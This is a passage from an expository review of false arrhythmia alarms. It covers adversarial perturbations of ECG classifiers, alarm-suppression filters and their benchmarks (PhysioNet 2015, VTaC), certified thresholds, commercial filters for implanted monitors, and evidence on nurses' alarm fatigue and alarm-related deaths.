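In 2020, research in *Nature Medicine* showed that someone can also cause these failures deliberately, by making small, carefully chosen changes to an ECG that flip a neural network's label. These changes are typically invisible to a human reader, according to *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*. They work because thousands of tiny alterations can all push the score in the same direction. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* points out that linear models are vulnerable too, so going back to simpler classifiers would not remove the problem.

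One defence is to train on altered examples, which takes a lot of computing. Another is to classify many noisy copies of the same ECG and combine the answers, which may be too slow for live monitoring. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, instead train a network to separate the shape of the heartbeat from everything else in the signal. Under attack, its F1 score was 0.632, compared with 0.541 for a defence that smooths the results, but it still got many labels wrong.

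The threat to a worn device seems remote. An attacker would normally need to alter the signal between the sensor and the classifier, and anyone with that much access could more easily change the displayed result or silence the alarm. Ordinary security measures, such as encrypted connections and signed software updates, therefore matter more than a hardened classifier. The risk is greater when someone who controls the recording would gain from a false diagnosis, such as a person submitting their own ECG to an insurer.

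Radar is more exposed in principle because it picks up radio waves from anything in the room. An attacker would find it difficult to match a small, precise change to a patient's moving chest from a distance, but would need much less skill to block the signal. If the monitor reported the lost signal as a technical fault, someone would at least come to the bedside.

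## Algorithms that filter out false alarms, and the true alarms they silence

An alarm filter is a second algorithm that checks an alarm the monitor has raised and may suppress it. It can be more selective than the monitor because it can use more signals. But it can only remove alarms, so it cannot catch arrhythmias the monitor missed, and every true alarm it silences adds another missed arrhythmia.

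### Checking the ECG against the pulse

Most intensive-care patients wear a finger clip that records a PPG signal, and some also have a catheter that measures the pressure in an artery. A loose electrode disturbs the ECG but not the blood flow. If the ECG shows no QRS complex for five seconds while the finger clip records six normal pulses, the heart has not stopped.

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple filter that calculates the heart rate from the arterial pressure, or from the PPG signal if there is no usable pressure, and suppresses the alarm if that rate contradicts it. An alarm for a heart rate above 140 would not sound if the pulse rate was 80. For asystole, the filter also requires a clear pulse signal before it suppresses the alarm, because a stopped heart and a detached finger clip both produce a poor one.

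The researchers warn that this filter is particularly unsuitable for VT. Five ventricular beats at 120 a minute last about two and a half seconds, which is too short to change an average pulse rate much. Ventricular beats can also pump so little blood that no pulse reaches the finger, so a missing pulse may mean either an artefact or a heart that is pumping dangerously little blood. A fast pulse doesn't confirm VT either. One of the false VT alarms illustrated in *VTaC* came from a patient in AF whose QRS complexes had become wide. The patient's heart was beating fast, but the beats did not start in the lower chambers.

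According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, an early filter based on arterial pressure removed 59.7% of false alarms but also silenced 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms. It silenced no true alarms for the other arrhythmias.

Movement, disconnected sensors, and clots in the arterial catheter can also disrupt pulse signals, according to Clifford and colleagues. A patient who waves an arm can disturb an electrode and the finger clip at the same moment, so the pulse signal often fails when it is needed to check the ECG.

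### The 2015 challenge and its score

Much of the research on alarm filters goes back to a competition that PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, held in 2015. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, covering asystole, VT, ventricular fibrillation or flutter, and extremely slow or fast heart rates. They released 750 for training and kept 500 secret for testing. Programs could use only data from before the alarm in one event, but also the 30 seconds after it in the other.

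The organisers scored each program with the formula

$$\text{Score}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN}$$

TP is the number of true alarms the filter keeps, TN the false alarms it suppresses, FP the false alarms it keeps and FN the true alarms it silences. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The factor of five penalises silenced true alarms. At a score of about 85, silencing one true alarm lowers the score 4.4 times as much as keeping one false alarm, which is a mild penalty when the alarm can signal a dying patient. In the VTaC test set, which has 137 true alarms and 345 false ones, a filter that kept every alarm would score 28.4, while one that silenced every alarm would score 33.5. By this measure, switching the VT alarm off is better than leaving it on unfiltered, which no hospital would accept. The score can rank filters that keep nearly all true alarms, but a filter with a high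 score isn't necessarily safe.

The winning scores were 81.39 without data from after the alarm and 85.04 with it. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning entries suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones when they had to decide at once. With 30 more seconds, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. However, that wait uses up a sixth of the three minutes in which a shock is most likely to save a patient with persistent VT.

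### A larger test for VT alarms

The competition's test set had only 221 VT alarms, about a fifth of them true. An MIT-led team built VTaC to replace it, with 5,037 VT alarms from three American hospitals and three monitor manufacturers. Of these, 1,441 were true and the other 71% were false. Every recording has ECG, 91% have PPG and 36% have arterial pressure.

At least two experts labelled each alarm. An alarm counted as true if there were five or more ventricular beats in a row at over 100 a minute, so "true" means that the monitor named the rhythm correctly, not that the patient needed treatment. *VTaC* includes no detailed clinical information, so when a filter silences a true alarm, researchers can't tell whether it signalled a harmless run of five beats or the start of a cardiac arrest.

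The test is also somewhat easier than real monitoring. The experts labelled 5,742 alarms and disagreed on 21% of them. The team removed 392 alarms because nobody had resolved the disagreement, 102 because the label remained uncertain and 211 because the signal was unreadable. Those removed make up one alarm in eight, and a filter on a live monitor would have to decide about them too. The team took no more than five alarms from any one recording. This gives a good variety of patients, but a nurse looking after someone with hundreds of false alarms would hear a very different mix.

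Older methods transferred poorly to VTaC. The program that had won the real-time event with a score of 81.39 scored 67.32 on VTaC. VT is the hardest of the five alarm types, which probably explains much of the drop. Of the eleven methods the team tried, a convolutional network scored highest, at 80.08.

### Training a network with a model of blood pressure

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) raised the score to 85.08 in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*. Their convolutional network reads the ten seconds before the alarm. During training, it learns to classify the alarm and, as a second task, to reproduce the patient's arterial pressure.

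For this task the researchers used the Windkessel model, which treats the arteries as an elastic chamber. Each heartbeat pushes blood in and stretches the walls, and the blood then drains out through the small vessels:

$$C\,\frac{dP_w}{dt}=Q(t)-\frac{P_w}{R_p}\qquad\qquad P(t)=P_w(t)+R_c\,Q(t)$$

$Q$ is the flow from the heart, $P$ is the pressure in the artery, and $P_w$ is the part of that pressure stored in the stretched walls. $C$ measures how easily the walls stretch, $R_p$ is the resistance of the small vessels, and $R_c$ is the resistance of the large vessels near the heart.

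The network estimates six numbers from the signals: the heart rate, the share of each beat during which the heart ejects blood, the strength of the ejection, and the values of $C$, $R_p$ and $R_c$. The model turns these into a pressure curve, and training adjusts the network to bring that curve closer to the measured pressure. If an artefact makes the ECG look like 180 beats a minute while the artery pulses 80 times, a network that relies on the artefact will produce a curve far from the measured one. Training therefore favours ECG features that agree with the circulation. An ordinary small network does the same job for the PPG signal without any equations.

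The researchers remove the pressure model after training, so the filter runs at the bedside without simulation. It can also classify alarms from patients who have no arterial catheter.

Counts are easier to judge than scores. The table reconstructs them for the 482 test alarms from the published rates:

| Filter | True alarms kept | True alarms silenced | False alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Score |
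|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 0 | 345 | 0 | 28.4 |
| 2015 winner | 129 | 8 | 128 | 217 | 67.3 |
| Best network in *VTaC* | 126 | 11 | 50 | 295 | 80.0 |
| Network trained with the pressure model | 131 | 6 | 46 | 299 | 85.0 |

For the last row, the formula gives

$$\frac{131+299}{131+299+46+5\times 6}=\frac{430}{506}=0.850$$

The small difference from 85.08 comes from rounding and from averaging five training runs. The filter silences 87% of the false alarms and 4.4% of the true ones. Because the test had so few true alarms, the real share of them silenced could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

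The five-point improvement over the earlier network amounts to nine alarms, with five more true ones kept and four more false ones suppressed. A different set of 482 alarms could easily have given another ranking.

The pressure model itself may have contributed little. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues call it the main reason for the improvement, but their own comparisons make this doubtful. Their basic network scored 80.84. Training it on artificially disturbed signals and adding an ordinary reconstruction of pressure and pulse, with no physics, raised the score to 84.16. The pressure model added another 0.92, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. The error in the simulated pressure also fell by only 2% to 3% during training. The physics did seem to help when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labelled alarms, the full method scored 64.7, about the same as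 a network without reconstruction scored with 10%.

### Missing signals and corrupted ones

The researchers also tested what happens when a sensor fails. They either removed a signal and told the network that it was missing, or replaced it with random noise and let the network treat it as real. The table shows how many points the score fell in each case:

| Signal affected | Missing | Replaced by noise |
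|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure | 1.33 | 4.98 |
| PPG | 4.85 | 6.42 |
| Both | 5.18 | 10.15 |

Corrupted signals did more harm than missing ones in every case. The figures come from a single run, but the pattern makes sense because a network can fall back on the ECG only if it can detect that the pulse signal is gone. A filter should therefore check the quality of the pulse signal before using it, and discard it if it is bad. Random noise is fairly easy to recognise, so movement that makes the finger clip record a false rhythm could be worse, but the researchers did not test that.

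### How the threshold decides what is lost

A filter's network estimates the probability that an alarm is real, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the filter silences it. This choice can matter more than the network's design.

Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, trained a network on VTaC and chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which gives a silenced true alarm no more weight than a false alarm left on. In their test, the filter suppressed 459 of 536 false alarms but silenced 51 of 227 true ones, or 22%. That result would score about 66 under the 2015 formula. No hospital could use a filter that silenced more than one in five true VT alarms, though the researchers present it as a way to reduce alarm fatigue. The network was also weaker than others, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.96 for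 the one trained with the pressure model. One possible reason is the ECG filter the paper describes, which keeps only frequencies of 1 to 3 cycles a second and would flatten the QRS complex, although the 3 may be a misprint for 30.

In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) used the recordings from the 2015 competition and an unadjusted threshold of 50%. The program missed 65 of 158 true alarms. Its confidence was above 80% in 73% of all its errors, counting both missed true alarms and false alarms it let through, so suppressing alarms only when confidence was high would not have prevented most of them.

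High AUCs can hide the same problem. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of up to 0.973 on VTaC, but Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues point out that the method uses data from after the alarm. The error rates also look wrong. The paper reports that one network recognised 93% of true alarms and 85% of false ones, and that 94% of the alarms it called true were true. Because only 29% of the alarms were true, those figures can't all be right. They fit almost exactly if the true and false labels were swapped, which would mean the network silenced 15% of the true alarms, not 7%.

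Better use of unlabelled recordings may improve the networks, though they will still need a threshold for silencing alarms. In July and August 2026 the VTaC team added thousands of unlabelled alarms to the database, for a total of 17,131 recordings. In *SL-S4Wave*, Wu, Deep and colleagues (2026) pretrain a network on such data by training it to give similar outputs for a signal before and after noise removal, and different outputs for signals from different patients. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on VT alarms, especially when few labels are available.

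### A limit on silenced alarms

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tried to guarantee statistically that the threshold was safe. Their filter suppresses an alarm that is very unlikely to be true, retains one that is likely to be true and defers the rest for review. A VT alarm on a live monitor can't wait for review, so a deferred one would have to sound unless somebody was always watching the screen.

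The guarantee limits the share of suppressed alarms that are true, for example to 5%, with 95% confidence. To check a threshold, the researchers apply it to a set of labelled calibration alarms, count the true ones among those it suppresses and calculate the highest true-alarm rate compatible with that count. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. For a single threshold, 59 suppressed calibration alarms with no true ones among them are enough to certify a 5% limit. If the threshold is one of 885 candidates, as in the researchers' original design, 191 suppressed alarms are needed, again with no true ones.

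Many of the 885 candidates combined a probability threshold with a second score for the reliability of the signals. The second score did not help, and a simpler version with 59 probability thresholds did better. On the official VTaC test set, it suppressed between 256 and 265 alarms in each of three training runs, including one to three true alarms. On average, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones.

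That balance is more cautious than that of the best filter in the table above, which suppressed 87% of false alarms and silenced 4.4% of true ones. The difference comes mainly from the threshold. When Syed and Yasaei set their threshold to maximise the 2015 score instead, their network silenced four true alarms, let through 63 false ones and scored 83.3. Their plausible range for that score, 78.5 to 86.8, includes both the earlier network's 80.08 and the 85.08 of the network trained with the pressure model.

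The certification was much less robust. On the official split, the researchers chose the threshold and checked it on the same calibration alarms, which their statistical correction allows. They also ran a stricter version, in which they chose the threshold on some alarms and checked it on others. For this they pooled all of VTaC and repeated the experiment 15 times with different data splits and training runs. The number of runs that met the 5% limit fell from 11 to one with 885 candidates, and from 14 to six with 59. Using the first group of alarms to decide how many candidates to try raised the number to eight, but the researchers devised that rule after seeing the poor results.

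Most runs that failed certification had too few calibration alarms to prove that they hadn't silenced too many true alarms, so failing doesn't necessarily mean that they had. Syed and Yasaei estimate that every run would pass with about 4,000 calibration alarms for 885 candidates, or 2,000 for 59. They had about 1,555. The San Francisco units described earlier produced nearly 4,000 VT alarms in a month, so a large hospital could collect enough. Experts would have to label them all, and many would come from the same few patients, which would make them less informative than the calculation assumes.

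The correction is worthwhile despite its drawbacks. When the researchers worked without it and took the highest threshold that stayed within 5% on the calibration alarms, that threshold exceeded 5% on new alarms in ten of the 15 runs.

### Two different rates of lost alarms

The guarantee covers the share of suppressed alarms that are true. A doctor would more naturally ask what share of true alarms the filter suppresses, which can be very different. Across the three training runs in the pooled experiment, the filter had 4,323 chances to silence a true alarm. With 885 candidates and a limit of 5%, it silenced 105, or 2.4%. With a limit of 10%, it silenced 690, or 16%.

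The filter with the 10% limit had not broken its guarantee. It suppressed 10,138 alarms, and the 690 true ones were only 6.8% of them. The two rates differ because they have different denominators. If a filter suppresses a fraction *s* of all alarms, a fraction *r* of the suppressed alarms are true, and a fraction *π* of all alarms are true, then

$$\text{share of true alarms silenced}=\frac{r\times s}{\pi}$$

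The filter silenced 67% of all alarms (*s* = 0.67), and 28.6% of all alarms were true (*π* = 0.286). The share of true alarms that were silenced was therefore 2.3 times the share of silenced alarms that were true. If the second share had reached its 10% limit, the filter could have silenced 23% of the true alarms. The gap widens as true alarms become rarer, so a hospital considering such a filter should ask for both figures.

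The limit also applies only on average. About 6% of the alarms came from patients with no usable pulse signal. With a 5% limit, the simpler version suppressed 213 alarms in this group, of which 16 (7.5%) were true, compared with 2.9% in patients with all signals. The numbers are small, but a higher risk is expected when the filter has no pulse signal to check the ECG against. Syed and Yasaei note that refusing to suppress alarms in this group would have little downside, which seems a sensible rule for any such filter.

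### Are the test patients new?

VTaC gives recordings random names and releases no patient identifiers. Its creators kept all alarms from one recording in the same part of the data, but a patient with two recordings, perhaps from separate admissions, could have one in the training set and the other in the test set. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues describe the official split as "patient-level", but Syed and Yasaei point out that nobody outside the VTaC team can check this. Any overlap would inflate the scores, as it did in the heartbeat tests described earlier, but the overlap is probably modest because the recordings were randomly selected from a much larger collection.

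VTaC also doesn't list which hospital or monitor each recording came from, so researchers can't train a filter on two of the hospitals and test it on the third. That would be the obvious way to measure how well a filter works at a new hospital. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues tested their filter only on VTaC, and so did Syed and Yasaei.

### Filters already in use for implanted monitors

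Filters are used with implanted heart monitors, where decisions are less urgent. These monitors, also called loop recorders, are about a third the size of an AAA battery and sit under the skin of the chest for up to three years. Doctors use them mostly to find the cause of fainting or unexplained strokes. The monitors send suspicious recordings to a clinic, where staff review them, often the next working day.

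*A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* (Fitzgerald, May and colleagues, 2026) cites false-positive rates of 46% to 86% for these alerts, depending on why the patient has the device.

Medtronic's AccuRhythm is a set of convolutional networks that run on the company's servers and check two types of alert, AF and pauses. If a network labels an alert false, clinic staff never see it. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some alerts bypass the filter, including those that coincide with symptoms, AF lasting more than an hour and pauses in patients who rarely have them. These exceptions are a good safeguard because staff still see alerts for the events most likely to change treatment.

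Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, report that in tests on expert-labelled alerts, AccuRhythm removed 88.2% of false AF alerts and kept 99.2% of true ones. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of false alerts and kept all the true ones. If 60% of 1,000 AF alerts were false, the filter would hide about 529 false alerts and three true ones. That is a much better trade-off than any VT filter offers, provided the filter performs as well in routine use as in testing.

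### Workload in American and Scottish clinics

Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients who had Medtronic's LINQ II, the only model with AccuRhythm at the time, with 13,211 patients who had other implanted monitors. The data came from 140 American clinics between July 2022 and April 2024. For every 600 patients, the LINQ II produced 2,110 non-actionable alerts a year, and the other devices produced 5,078. At 11.3 minutes per alert, a figure from an earlier study, the difference comes to 559 hours of staff time a year, worth about $29,000.

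The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from AccuRhythm, because the devices also differed in their sensors and detection software, and the researchers didn't adjust for differences between the patients. Boston Scientific's monitors produced 7,907 non-actionable alerts per 600 patients, nearly twice as many as Biotronik's 4,232, although neither group had a filter that hid alerts. The LINQ II produced about half as many non-actionable alerts as Medtronic's other models. The study counted only alerts that reached the monitoring service, so any true alert that AccuRhythm hid would have been missing from the data, and the workload would have looked slightly lower.

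Medtronic paid the study's open-access fee, and two of the researchers were employees and shareholders of the company. Two others held shares in Octagos Health, the monitoring service that supplied the data.

Four hospitals switched on AccuRhythm for all their patients in May 2025. A Scottish study by Alexander and colleagues counted alerts in the same 445 patients before and after the change, which avoids the problem of comparing different devices. Nearly all the patients had the Reveal LINQ, an older model. The number of alerts that staff had to review fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509.

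AccuRhythm accounts for only part of that fall. It hid 1,007 alerts in the second period. Without it, staff would have seen 3,516, which is still 745 fewer than the year before. The filter removed 29% of the alerts in the second period, which is the better estimate of its effect. Again using published review times, the researchers estimate that this saved 185 to 218 hours a year.

Other things could explain the remaining fall. Only 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alerts, so changes in a few people would greatly affect the total. Contact with 104 patients' monitors was intermittent. The second period was also probably shorter than the researchers state. They describe 12 months of follow-up after 25 May 2025, but the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. At one hospital, the number of alerts to review rose from 112 to 147.

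Neither study measured missed arrhythmias. That would require reviewing a sample of the hidden alerts, which should be easy because the recordings are still on a server. Reviewing a few hundred chosen at random from routine use would reveal more about safety than counting the hours saved again.

### True alerts that need no response

Filters for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators face a different problem, because these devices record from inside the heart and pick up less noise. *A residual network for sensitive detection of true atrial arrhythmia* (Van Krimpen, Ploux and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week live trial of a network in one hospital. Of 307 alerts for AF or similar rhythms, 291 were true. The network had an F1 score of 99.0% for the true alerts, but because only 16 alerts were false, a program that called every alert true would have scored 97.3%.

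*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* cites a non-actionable rate of 73% to 90% for pacemaker and defibrillator transmissions. If most AF alerts are true and most transmissions need no response, removing artefacts can't reduce the work by much. Staff are largely reviewing real events they already know about or don't need to treat. Filtering those out would require the patient's history and medication rather than better signal analysis.

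The same limit applies in intensive care. If the San Francisco units had used the network trained with the pressure model, and it had performed as well there as on VTaC, it would have suppressed about 2,900 false VT alarms in the month and silenced about 22 true ones. But the monitors sounded more than 381,000 times that month, so total alarms would have fallen by less than 1%. Nurses might still trust VT alarms more if they were usually right, and that could be the main benefit.

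### Evidence from trials

All the VT results cited here come from stored recordings, not prospective bedside trials, and Syed and Yasaei state that their system is not validated for bedside use. Research has also depended heavily on a single set of recordings. Of the 28 publications on avoiding false arrhythmia alarms in the 2022 review by Chromik and colleagues, 20 came from the 2015 competition. The live test by Van Krimpen and colleagues was prospective, but it measured whether the labels were correct, not whether patients or staff benefited.

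The randomised trial by Fitzgerald and colleagues comes closest for implanted monitors, although it tested remote monitoring and not a filter. The researchers assigned 100 Australian patients with loop recorders either to remote monitoring without planned visits or to visits at six weeks, six months and a year. The typical delay in diagnosing an arrhythmia was less than a day with remote monitoring and 40 days without it. Staff time was about the same in both groups. The faster diagnosis shows why alerts are worth having, but if a filter hid a true alert, a patient with no planned visits would have no later appointment at which someone would find the missed event.

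A trial of a VT filter could begin by running the filter in the background, with every alarm still sounding, while researchers record which ones it would have suppressed. The most important events are rare. Excluding one patient with an implanted device, the San Francisco units had 12 true alarms in a month for VT lasting 30 seconds or more. To show with 95% confidence that a filter silences fewer than 1% of such alarms, researchers would need to record about 300 and find that it would have suppressed none. That would take one hospital of this size about two years, or ten such hospitals two and a half months. A second stage, in which only some units used the filter, would be needed to show whether nurses respond faster to the remaining alarms.

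## What false alarms cost in hospitals

The argument for alarm filters is that false alarms do harm. Hospitals worry most about alarm fatigue, in which staff who have heard too many alarms that needed no action respond slowly or not at all.

### How nurses adapt

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) notes that people in psychology experiments who hear many false alarms soon respond more slowly or stop responding. Ignoring alarms can also be a reasonable use of time. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms (one in 235) were actionable in a later study by Bonafide's group. A nurse who spent a minute checking each alarm would take nearly four hours to find one child who needed help, while the nurse's other patients waited.

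Nurses may also silence alarms, turn them down, switch them off or widen the limits that trigger them. Silencing stops an alarm that is already sounding, whereas widening a limit can prevent alarms for the rest of a patient's stay. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study from 2025, one intensive-care nurse said that if a patient's alarm had kept sounding for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered less well than staff had hoped.

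*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 58% of alarms, meaning that they silenced or deactivated them without looking for the cause, ignored them or responded late. The figure was 61% before the hospital introduced a manual on alarm management and 53% afterwards. Many of those alarms presumably needed no response, so the percentages don't measure how often patients were harmed.

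### Response times on video

The most direct evidence on alarm fatigue comes from cameras at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For the 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on an ordinary ward. The researchers counted each child's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours. When a new, potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. Times in the table are in minutes:

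| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | New alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
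| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The median response time on the ward, however, was no slower after 80 or more earlier alarms than after fewer than 30. The increase there came from the slowest responses, with a quarter of the alarms going unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

Workload could produce the same pattern. If a nurse spends an hour with another child, a loose sensor in the first child's room may keep raising alarms, and all of them will go unanswered until the nurse returns. The nurse's absence would then cause the many alarms rather than result from them. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. They describe the result only as consistent with alarm fatigue.

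Their larger study, published in 2017, did adjust for such factors. It covered 100 children and 38 nurses, and Healio reports that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. This is stronger evidence than the 2015 result, which was probably due at least partly to workload.

Other factors affected response times more. Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. They took 6.3 minutes when no relatives were in the room and 11.7 when relatives were there. If one of the child's earlier alarms had required treatment, they took 5.5 minutes; otherwise they took 10.7. They responded to lethal arrhythmia alarms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4. Nurses evidently adjust their pace to how likely they think an alarm is to matter.

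Nurses also seem to judge well which alarms need action. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* puts the average response to actionable alarms at under a minute. But a single 30-minute delay among 50 alarms would add only 36 seconds to the average, so even an average this short could include a dangerous delay.

A two-hour window is also too short to detect a habit that builds up over years. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become desensitised, or they may be better at recognising alarms that can wait. The 2017 study is therefore evidence against a short-term effect of non-actionable alarms, but it doesn't rule out a long-term one.

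Results from other units differ. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms, where cameras took a picture every five seconds. When no nurse was in the room, nurses responded to 26% of critical alarms within 90 seconds. Many of the nurses said they responded faster when parents were present, whereas the cameras in Philadelphia recorded slower responses when parents were present.

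Questionnaires also show only a loose link between alarms and fatigue. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (AF means alarm fatigue) reports a statistical model that explained about a fifth of the variation in nurses' fatigue scores. Its predictors included how often nurses reported non-actionable alarms, whether they silenced alarms and how much trust in them they had lost. Silencing and distrust are themselves symptoms of alarm fatigue, so even this link is partly circular.

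### Deaths linked to alarms

Two American death counts appear throughout the literature. The Joint Commission received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*). The US Food and Drug Administration received reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2010 (Koomen, Webster and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*).

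The two counts come to about 23 and 94 deaths a year. The large gap suggests that the counts depend heavily on who reports what to whom. Hospitals report to the Joint Commission voluntarily, so its count is probably too low. Neither count includes the number of patients monitored, which is needed to calculate a risk. Both are old, but Shah and Senapati still used them in June 2026.

False alarms don't necessarily cause the deaths described as "alarm-related". *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who died of breathing failure after staff turned off the alarms following surgery and did not turn them back on. Another patient died from lack of oxygen while the monitoring equipment was off. Staff may have switched the equipment off because of false alarms, or they may have forgotten to turn it on.

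The link between an incident and alarm fatigue is usually an investigator's judgement after the event. Lewandowska and colleagues describe a patient who died after staff failed to respond to alarms for a low heart rate. The nurses did not recall hearing the alarms, and the federal agency that investigated took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but the nurses could also have been out of earshot.

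In an analysis by Kukielka and colleagues, cited by Shah and Senapati, nearly all the telemetry incidents that led to severe temporary harm or death involved failures by people or in procedures, not in the monitoring technology. Shah and Senapati also attribute 47.1% of reported telemetry incidents to human errors, among which they include battery failures, wrongly connected leads and poor communication. A better rhythm classifier would not prevent battery failures or poor communication. Still, classifying incidents as human or technical can hide the effect of false alarms. If a nurse ignores a true alarm after 200 false ones, an investigator may record only the nurse's failure.

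The reports of deaths changed policy. From January 2014, the Joint Commission required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, according to AAMI's *Alarm Management Compendium* (2015). From January 2016, hospitals also had to set policies for managing those alarms and begin training staff.

### Staff time and stress

In the adult intensive care units of two Dutch hospitals, Koomen and colleagues counted 100 to 120 monitor alarms per nurse in an eight-hour shift, or about one every four minutes. Alarms from ventilators and drug pumps would add to that.

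Lewandowska and colleagues cite a claim that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time on alarms. In an eight-hour shift, that would be 168 minutes, or a minute and a half for each monitor alarm at the Dutch rate. This seems high, because nurses silence or ignore many alarms. Alarms from other machines would account for some of the time, but the 35% should be measured directly before anyone uses it to calculate savings.

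Most evidence on stress comes from asking nurses. Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of intensive-care nurses and excluded none for poor quality. In one study, 75% of nurses said alarms made them more physically exhausted, and 81.3% said alarms increased their workload. Exhausted nurses may also find alarms harder to bear, so a survey taken at one point in time can't separate cause from effect. In *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a survey of 400 Polish nurses, about 40% found alarm noises annoying and 22.7% said they became indifferent to repeated alarms.

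Researchers sometimes overstate findings when they cite them. Lewandowska and colleagues report that 93% of nurses in one survey thought alarm fatigue *may* cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. Bråberg and colleagues cite that review as saying that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue did cause this.

Experiments can test the effect on stress more directly. In *A quality improvement intervention simulation for reducing nuisance alarm’s effect*, 36 nurses updated fictional patient records for 30 minutes while responding to alarms, some using a copy of their unit's existing alarm system and others an improved version. Elmore's 2025 dissertation at the same university, *A SYSTEMS ENGINEERING APPROACH TO IMPROVE ALARM MANAGEMENT AND NURSE MENTAL WORKLOAD*, reports that a redesign made responses 37% more accurate and lowered emotional stress by 23% in testing. Half an hour of simulated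 work can't show whether fewer alarms would reduce burnout or keep nurses from leaving. Shah and Senapati also link constant alarms to higher levels of stress hormones, but neither simulation tested that link.

### Noise, sleep and delirium

Koomen and colleagues cite an average noise level of 71.9 decibels in intensive care units, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, with peaks of 96. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 35 decibels in hospitals, according to Lewandowska and colleagues, who name false alarms as one of the main sources of noise. Many of the loudest sounds come from equipment close to patients' ears.

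Alarms therefore very probably wake some patients. Doctors also worry that lost sleep contributes to delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in intensive care. But the studies cited here measured noise, not sleep or delirium. Pain, drugs, light and night-time care also disturb sleep, so halving the number of alarms might make little difference. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients' sleep and rates of delirium in units that reduced their alarms and in similar units that didn't.

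An alarm could also go straight to the nurse instead of sounding beside the patient. Koomen and colleagues argue that sounding it in a room with no staff only disturbs the patient and family, and existing device standards already allow forwarding. But Lewandowska and colleagues note that nurses in one American unit told researchers their phones and pagers sometimes lost the signal or delivered alarms late.

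### Fewer patients and a central monitoring unit

The simplest way to prevent false alarms is not to monitor patients who don't need it. In March 2014 the Cleveland Clinic began requiring doctors to give a reason from a standard list when they ordered telemetry. Technicians in its central unit covered four hospitals and called the nurses or an emergency team when they saw a problem.

Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the number of monitored patients fell by 15.5%. There were 126 cardiac or respiratory arrests in the 13 months before centralized monitoring and 122 in the 13 months after. With so few events, the true arrest rate could have fallen or risen by up to about a quarter. The article also gives no count of alarms or measure of fatigue, so it supports neither claim in its title.

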